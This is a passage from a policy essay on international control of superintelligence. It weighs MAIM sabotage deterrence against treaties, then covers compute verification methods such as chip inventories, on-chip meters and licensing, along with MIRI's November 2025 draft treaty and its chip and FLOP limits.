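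Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, who later helped draft the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. AIs that write software on their own are an acceptable product, but the same AIs could quickly switch to AI research or to building a cyberweapon. He adds that it would be hard to draw an earlier line at the abilities that make such research possible, because a model that gets better at programming generally gets better at AI research too, even if its developers don't intend it. Better tools can also make a model more capable after training, so a test during training may miss the danger.

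Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, leaving enough time to act. They also say a deterrent need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. If talks don't make clear what would provoke sabotage, they argue, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has gone too far.

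The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. But a government may not be able to tell whether the forbidden automation of research has happened at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI improving itself have arguably begun, because coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. An outsider would find it very hard to identify the week when that help became full automation.

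### What outsiders can see

Arnold thinks chips, computing and data centers are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government that watched only hardware would miss an advance of that kind.

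He adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for an intelligence agency to interpret, and that at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some of them at several sites. Spying can also make matters worse. An agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also bring home the rival's methods, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information about its progress. If each side thinks the other might attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack first.

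Abecassis finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand inspections. But a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. He suggests that governments would have to threaten targets that are not clearly dangerous to avoid this problem, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

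A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends the original paper and offers a better solution. A government could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. Rivals can see construction from outside, so they would not need inspectors to know that someone had started building one. The threat could keep existing data centers open to observation, though it would not reveal what they were doing.

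Hendrycks and Khoja answer the wider objection by saying that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They point to research on checking chip locations and inspecting data centers, and they argue that governments will adopt such methods only if they have a strong reason, which deterrence would supply. This is plausible, but it means MAIM would be most dangerous in its first years, when governments had made their threats but did not yet have the inspections.

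### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can recover from an attack by going back to an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many companies and locations, and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects, which slows them down but doesn't stop them. He admits that this is a small sample.

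Sabotage may not deter anyone if it only delays a project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that a government which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a government may as well pursue its project despite the threat.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula that helps here. It gives the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile, and it can be applied to a bid for AI dominance as well:

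V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

V* is the smallest payoff that would justify the attempt, I is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance of success, and D is the damage to the state if it fails. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage. If sabotage ends the project and does no other harm, D is zero and V* is 10. A government that valued world dominance at more than ten times the cost of the project would still go ahead. If failure also brought a war that did 100 units of damage, V* would rise to 910.

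The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Abecassis doubts that MAIM could stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which threatens to harm whoever commits the act even if it succeeds. Denial is usually more stable, but when the prize is control of the world, it has to be almost certain to work. If it isn't, a government has to threaten punishment, which here means attacks on targets beyond the AI project.

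Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival that expects sabotage has to divert money from research to protection. If it buries its data centers and refuses all talks, it reveals its intentions, and others can prepare. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay dangerous projects for some years, until governments can move to a system with better verification. This is a reasonable defence of delay, but it is a much weaker claim than that nobody would dare to bid for dominance.

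Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. Better algorithms and faster chips do not depend on a few giant data centers, so sabotage would hardly affect them. Developers could eventually surpass today's most advanced models without using any site large enough to attack. A chip cap has the same weakness, because each permitted chip could do more every year.

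### Sabotage and the danger of war

The RAND authors' most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. As Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hardly credible. Yet each would watch the other's progress with near paranoia and might attack because of a mistake. Rehman and colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

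Rivals could also deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centers and hiding its progress. That would be a gamble, but Wildeford and Delaney don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

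Covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the safer options, may gradually stop working if companies use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM would then depend on missiles alone. A government that wrongly believed a rival's site was being used to train a dangerous model might fire on the site and risk nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues reviewed the question again in October 2026. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This would be especially likely if the other side's AIs were obviously improving themselves very fast. So the threat might be least credible early on, when sabotage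 is safest, and most credible in a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race. They argue that a government that fears subjugation will consider an attack even if nobody has proposed MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, agreed red lines and an escalation ladder with mild first steps would make such an attack less likely. They also reject the RAND critique's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", and argue that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. They answer the objection that nobody today regards AI training as an act of war by saying that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

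This is a good argument that MAIM is better than an unrestrained race. It doesn't show that MAIM is better than a treaty with inspections, or that two governments that distrust each other would accept the same escalation ladder. For instance, China might regard covert sabotage as a mild first step, while the United States might treat it as an attack on critical infrastructure.

### The odds, and strategies without sabotage

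Delaney put numbers on the argument, for the case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these make

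0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about one in four. The figures are personal guesses, but they are useful because they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not. A government that relied on it alone would be accepting a three in four chance, by this estimate, that events would go some other way.

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, and keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind. They would also harden, conceal and disperse their data centers. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country would suddenly have a monopoly. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,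 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

These strategies avoid the risk of a hasty attack, but they do nothing to prevent superintelligence. If Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress, as he admits he might be, two well-protected projects could race all the way to superintelligence with nothing to stop them. Dispersing and hiding data centers would also make chips much harder to account for, so a government that followed this advice would give up part of what it needs to verify a treaty later.

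### Replacing a treaty or enforcing one

On one reading, MAIM makes a treaty unnecessary, because fear of sabotage would restrain even governments that would never sign one. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty.

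But they also describe its tools as "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements", and say that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In this second view, the threat of sabotage pushes rivals to negotiate, and sabotage later punishes those that cheat. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further and suggests that governments might agree to concentrate their computing in fewer places and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is used for. These terms resemble chip accounting with a use limit, but without a ceiling.

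A game from *Against racing to AGI* helps separate the two views. Each of two countries either races or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but does better to race if its rival races. If sabotage reduces the lone racer's reward from 3 to 2, holding back becomes the better choice as long as the rival also holds back. But if both are already racing, neither wants to stop first, because it would fall from 1 point to 0.

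On these numbers, deterrence can keep two countries in an agreement but can't get them to enter one. They would have to stop together, and each would need evidence that the other had stopped. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion without using a game, arguing that whether MAIM could last for years depends crucially on verification, because without it each side is under pressure to cheat first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory, to examine whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

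Abecassis would use deterrence to enforce a much earlier limit. He suggests drawing the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centers, both of which rivals could observe far more easily than automated research. This would mean accepting the loss of some of AI's benefits. The treaty that he, Scher and colleagues published that November takes this approach, with monitored chips, a ban on large training runs and, as a last resort, disruption of a project that breaks the rules.

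Violations of an earlier red line, such as a limit on chips, are easier to detect. But if governments would hesitate to attack a data center that was training a dangerous model, they would hesitate even more to attack one that merely had too many chips. A treaty could help, because a government that had agreed to a limit could not so easily call the extra chips harmless.

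## 2025 and 2026: checking how chips are used, and why that requires counting them

A government needs to know what its rivals' chips are doing, whether it relies on a treaty or on the threat of sabotage. From late 2024, several groups of researchers studied how inspectors could find out. Others wanted to build the limits into the chips, so that less would depend on inspectors.

### Two ceilings and a remote switch

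Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, proposed two hard limits in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*. One caps the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful. The other caps the speed at which an AI system may run at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, and is meant to keep it from operating too quickly.

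The speed ceiling addresses a danger that training limits miss. A developer could legally train a model with 10^26 FLOP, then use a million H100s to run copies of it that work together on AI research. That is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. Because Aguirre counts connected models as one system, the copies together could use only a tenth of those chips. The rule is harder to apply to ordinary products. He approximates a model's speed by the speed of the cluster that runs it, so a popular chatbot could exceed the ceiling even though its users' conversations are unrelated.

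His total of 10^27 FLOP would include ordinary training, data preparation, later refinement, and the training of any larger model whose outputs the developer used as training data. If the larger model's training didn't count, a developer could train a very large model, keep it private, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. An inspector can't measure this total with a meter on a chip, because it depends on which models and data the developer has used over several years.

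Aguirre would enforce the ceilings with security features in the chips. A connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor could be the manufacturer or several governments sharing control. Each permission would cover a small amount of computation, so withholding the next one would switch the cluster off. The United States would first act alone, asking companies to pause training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An agreement with China and the other chip-making countries would come next, with an international agency that receives usage reports directly from the hardware.

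Aguirre argues that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate for all this to work. He admits that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and that better algorithms might force the ceiling down or make it irrelevant. No AI had reached the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP when he wrote. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026 to guard against the same capabilities. Aguirre also concedes that a ceiling this high probably won't prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society, and he relies on liability law and licensing for that.

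### Meters and licences on the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs everywhere. Its example limits are 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster. The cluster limit resembles Aguirre's speed ceiling, but it measures the hardware at a site, regardless of what the owner runs on it. The two limits are poorly matched, because a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

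In their plan, the hardware would stop the run automatically. A small secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with each AI chip, would count the chip's operations. Each intermediate result that one chip passed to another would carry a digital receipt for the computation behind it. The receipts would add up to the total for the whole model, and the processors would halt the run when that total reached the cap. Engineers call these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. They still needed years of development when Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote.

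A cruder method, offline licensing, could reach existing chips through a firmware update within about a year. Each licence would allow a chip a set number of operations, after which the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. If each licence covered 10^21 FLOP, about a month's work for one H100, a cloud company with 10,000 H100s would need 10,000 new licences every month just to keep serving its customers. Together those licences would permit 10^25 FLOP, and the company could use all of it for a forbidden training run, because the meter counts operations without regard to their purpose. Offline licensing therefore works like a chip cap that regulators can adjust every month. To limit training alone, they would still have to check what the licensed chips had done.

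Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose chips that encrypt a finished model, so nobody can release it without a key from an outside body. This would slow the spread of dangerous models but not stop a laboratory from misusing its own.

They combine these devices with controls on the chips themselves, including a register of production and ownership, export limits, and production quotas modelled partly on the American quotas for controlled drugs. The production quotas are a true cap on the number of chips. The devices also depend on the register, because they would not cover older chips that lack meters, as is also the case in Shavit's scheme.

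Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his plan. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) partly supports him. The H100 has counters that record its operations, data traffic and power use. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can reach them through the firmware. They might be good enough for checking a company that cooperates with its regulator, but they would be weak evidence against a government determined to cheat.

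### Why a ban on training needs an inventory

Most of the verification studies leave the limit in the law and ask how outsiders could check compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, break the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove:

1. Its reports of how it used its large data centers are accurate.
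2. The uses it reported comply with the rules.
3. Those data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

If all four are true, no large violation can have taken place. Strong evidence for three of them is of little use if the fourth is easy to fake, because a cheat will fake that one.

Inspectors can check reported work by examining it, but to show that no work went unreported, they also need to know how much computing the country has. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. It reports using 68 million for inference and permitted training, and says the chips were idle for the other 4 million. If the chips were instead running at 40% utilisation during those hours, they would have performed about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times the level at which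 Scher and colleagues' ban begins. To rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP that month, inspectors would have to account for about 99% of the chip-hours. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for just over 90%.

A mistake in the count does as much damage as a false report. If the company really has 101,000 chips, the uncounted 1,000 provide 720,000 chip-hours, enough for 10^24 FLOP, even if inspectors have accounted for every hour of the other 100,000. Inspectors also need an inventory to search for hidden data centers, because they can't tell whether chips are missing until they know how many the factories made and where those chips went.

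Baker and colleagues would let owners declare whole clusters rather than register individual chips, though a register would make the declarations easier to check. Either way, inspectors need a reliable total of chips. Baker and colleagues chose to account for AI chips because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

Some agreements could work without an inventory of chips. For example, a company can prove that it tested a particular model for dangerous abilities without revealing how many chips it owns. A ban on large training runs is much harder to verify, because it requires evidence that no such run happened anywhere.

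Baker and colleagues also designed the methods only for violations that take thousands of chips and several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so enforcing a ban at 10^24 would already require detecting smaller violations than the methods were designed for. Baker and colleagues expect that no fixed limit will hold indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced AI while governments prepare defences. If governments needed more time, they could restrict the manufacture and purchase of AI hardware, though this would be costly. A chip cap could therefore keep a use limit enforceable for longer.

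### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle provide evidence for all four claims, and a treaty would use several at once.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
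| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the reports | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs of activity | Small violations can disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
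| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other governments can't easily check the findings |

In a check using the sensors, power meters would give inspectors an estimate of how much work the chips did in total. The company would report the jobs that made up this work, and inspectors would repeat parts of some jobs on a separate cluster that both sides had examined, much as Shavit proposed in 2023. If the results match, the reports are probably true. If the reported jobs also add up to the measured total, the chips had little capacity left for a secret training run.

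If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. In practice, they would sometimes fail together. For example, whistleblower programs and interviews both work badly if only a few loyal people know about the violation. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The early years of a treaty would therefore depend heavily on human sources, whose effectiveness they call unclear.

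### What inspectors could do now

Counting chips is the part of verification that could start at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write that inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips, secret sites may be hard to find, and developers may be able to make many sites work as one. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (May 2026) concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed proposed training limits by spreading the work over many sites, each too small to require registration. If that is right, inspectors can learn less from the size of a single site than they had hoped,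 and the total number of chips matters more.

Checking what the chips do is much harder. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They were more hopeful about one kind of flexHEG, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then attach to existing chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also liked the idea of restricting the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links among themselves but an outside connection just fast enough to send text to users, and too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The idea is attractive because it separates inference from training, which neither a chip cap nor a meter can do. But the researchers would use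 such limits only alongside other controls, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require purpose-built devices in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides had verified and could use for confidential tests. They judged that governments could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to verify even after five years.

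MIRI's researchers sound more optimistic than Oxford's, since they thought governments could probably verify many agreements even if the need came very soon. The two groups differ mainly in how much access they expect inspectors to have. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so inspectors inside the data center can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work, so their checks have to work without exposing those secrets. The studies aren't fully independent, since Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND-led paper.

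In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Physical inspections, export controls and rough monitoring of power use are ready. Meters on chips, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware still need research. On-chip mechanisms could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

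Governments can impose new devices only while a few manufacturers dominate, a period Ansari expects to end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If work started in 2026 and took six to eight years, the devices would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. These ratings are one author's reading of published research, and secret work may be further ahead.

Measured from the start of a serious effort, the main estimates are:

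| Task | Time needed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips at declared sites | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Set up whistleblower programs and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| License existing chips through firmware | Within a year | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Design and test a flexHEG for existing chips | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Verify rules on what data centers compute | Within five years | Harack and colleagues |
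| Develop on-chip meters and spread them widely | Six to eight years or more | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

A treaty that took effect in 2027 could thus count declared chips from the start, but for several years its checks on how chips are used would depend on how much governments let inspectors see.

### Chips that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten asked in 2026 how small a violation could become before each part of a treaty stopped working. They are fairly confident about monitored sites, where inspectors can watch each chip and have the power cut if they still have doubts. Cutting the power is a reliable last resort, but it replaces a limit on use with a ban on using the chips at all. New chips are also manageable, because so few factories can make them. The weak point is undeclared chips that owners already have.

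A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a shipping container. In one test, software searching satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one.

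Sales records help to fill the gap. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, but it attributes 1.1 million of them to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed its data centers. Their estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

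Hidden chips are a bigger problem when the threshold is low. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Aguirre's high ceiling is therefore much easier to verify than MIRI's low one, although it permits far more powerful models. But a site with 100,000 would reach 10^27 within ten months. A treaty can require a more thorough search for hidden chips, or it can be designed to work even if a share of them stays hidden, as Plan A (July 2026) is.

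### Secrets, spies and false alarms

Companies and governments would give away much less in a chip count than in a check on use. Baker and colleagues note that a report on how a company used its chips reveals models, data and algorithms worth stealing, while a report on which chips it owns mostly reveals the location and size of its data centers. An enemy could use this to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This suggests that governments might agree to a chip count well before they agree to checks on use.

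Protecting the more sensitive reports requires special technology, such as Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent chips. The two sides first agree on a test program. The developer then supplies its model in encrypted form, and the hardware runs the program and releases only the result, so nobody sees the model. A pass or fail carries one bit of information, so even a thousand tests could not reveal a model with billions of parameters. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into the current versions.

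Verification devices could be used for spying. A government would worry that a foreign network tap was copying its models, or that a foreign chip contained a hidden weakness. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could physically alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw introduced during design or manufacturing is a greater danger because it would affect the whole production run. Ansari's standard is that tampering should leave traces inspectors can find, as it does with the seals the IAEA puts on nuclear material. That would help against a country that altered its own chips, but not against a supplier that compromised them before delivery.

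Like Belfield's certificates, remote switches would let foreigners shut down a country's AI industry. Several authors would require a group of governments to approve each licence. If approval had to be unanimous, any government could stop everyone's chips by refusing to renew. If a majority were enough, a bloc of allies could still shut down a rival. A register of chips gives nobody that power, which is another reason countries without their own chip industry might accept it more easily.

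False alarms are the least studied drawback. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Software that also uses network traffic and other signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

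Even 95% accuracy would be too low for routine use. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 jobs, ten of which are forbidden, with software that misclassifies 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of permitted ones. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs but also flag about 500 permitted ones, so only about 2% of the flagged jobs would be forbidden. Inspectors would need a second, more precise check before they accused anyone.

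Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, investigate the site, and then demand more intrusive checks. They would call for a temporary pause or partial penalties only after these steps. Even a short pause is a large loss for the owner, since stopping 100,000 H100s for three days would lose 7.2 million chip-hours.

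## November 2025: a ban on large training runs with chips gathered in monitored sites

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that would put nearly all AI chips in sites where inspectors can watch them, ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and ban research that would let developers do more with less computation. The purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers learn how to do it safely, which could take decades. They designed the agreement around the current limits of verification. Inspectors can already count and guard AI chips, but most methods for checking what the chips compute still need years of work.

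The four authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction, but they argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. They also think the halt has to cover every country. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

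The draft revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both texts have 15 articles and the same main limits, but they differ in who makes the decisions and how much research they ban.

### Limits on training

Under Article IV, a developer may carry out any training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, and larger runs are illegal.

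Training a model with 10^23 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation. A company planning such a run first gives the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff, its code, supervised access to its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site, and both have to approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Once training begins, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the American or Chinese government objects.

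By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The proposal would let people keep using these models, partly because many are free to download and governments can't recall the copies, but it would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training them further. The article has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the limit but total 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could still refuse to approve them.

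The draft also counts operations better than Miotti and Wasil's treaty does. It uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so each 8-bit operation counts as one and a developer can't get under the limit by switching to a lower precision.

Article I bans superintelligence itself, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Officials could then enforce the broad ban using a numerical limit, which Miotti's 2026 proposal does not provide.

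### Gathering the chips

Article V applies to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links between servers that total more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. A standard server holds eight H100s, so a laboratory could keep two servers in a building without Article V applying, but not three. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

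Each state would have 120 days to find all its larger groups of chips, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Companies would still own their chips. Big data centers could stay where they are and keep serving customers once inspectors had set up monitoring. Groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move to a larger site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate.

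An appendix sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Under monitoring by | Main ways to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | Mandatory reports, satellite images, power use |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with data center builders |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | Inspections, sales records, smuggling investigations |
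| Above 16 | Year 2 | Whistleblowers, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

The article gives a state 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into monitored sites, but the appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones, so a government acting in good faith could easily miss the deadline. Smuggling makes the task harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

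After that, an owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials had seen them destroyed, because somebody might repair them.

Article VI extends the monitoring to new chips, from the factory until they are installed in a declared site. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China. The rule for machines is stricter because a country that joined, built a factory and then withdrew could go on making chips for many years, whereas chips become obsolete fairly quickly. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines.

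Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites.

Inspectors at the declared sites would verify how chips were used, with methods that other researchers had studied. If the technical body decided that these methods could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This is a sensible fallback while the technology is immature, but it could leave large parts of the AI industry idle in the first years.

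### Why sixteen chips

The cluster limit only makes sense together with the limits on training. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

At 16-bit precision, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. With 8-bit arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume, both times are halved. The book described eight chips as a clearly safe number, and its treaty doubles that to 16. Eight chips would need about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision.

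The limit works less well against someone who owns many small clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 chips would cost about $25 million and, if they could work together as efficiently as a single site, would pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. Article V forbids this, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors would have to discover that the 50 sites were connected, and none of them has to be declared on its own. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that even a single cluster of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

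Better algorithms are a greater threat to the limit. At the threefold yearly improvement that the draft assumes, the work of 16 chips would after three years take only

16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6 of a chip.

An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so 0.6 of an H100 has the capacity of about two to six home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

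The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only the first long phase of training. Estimates for recent models vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three estimates of roughly three or four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds a rate of 16 to 60 times a year, including gains from later refinement.

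| Yearly fall in computation | Chips needed after one year | After three years | Time until one chip is enough |
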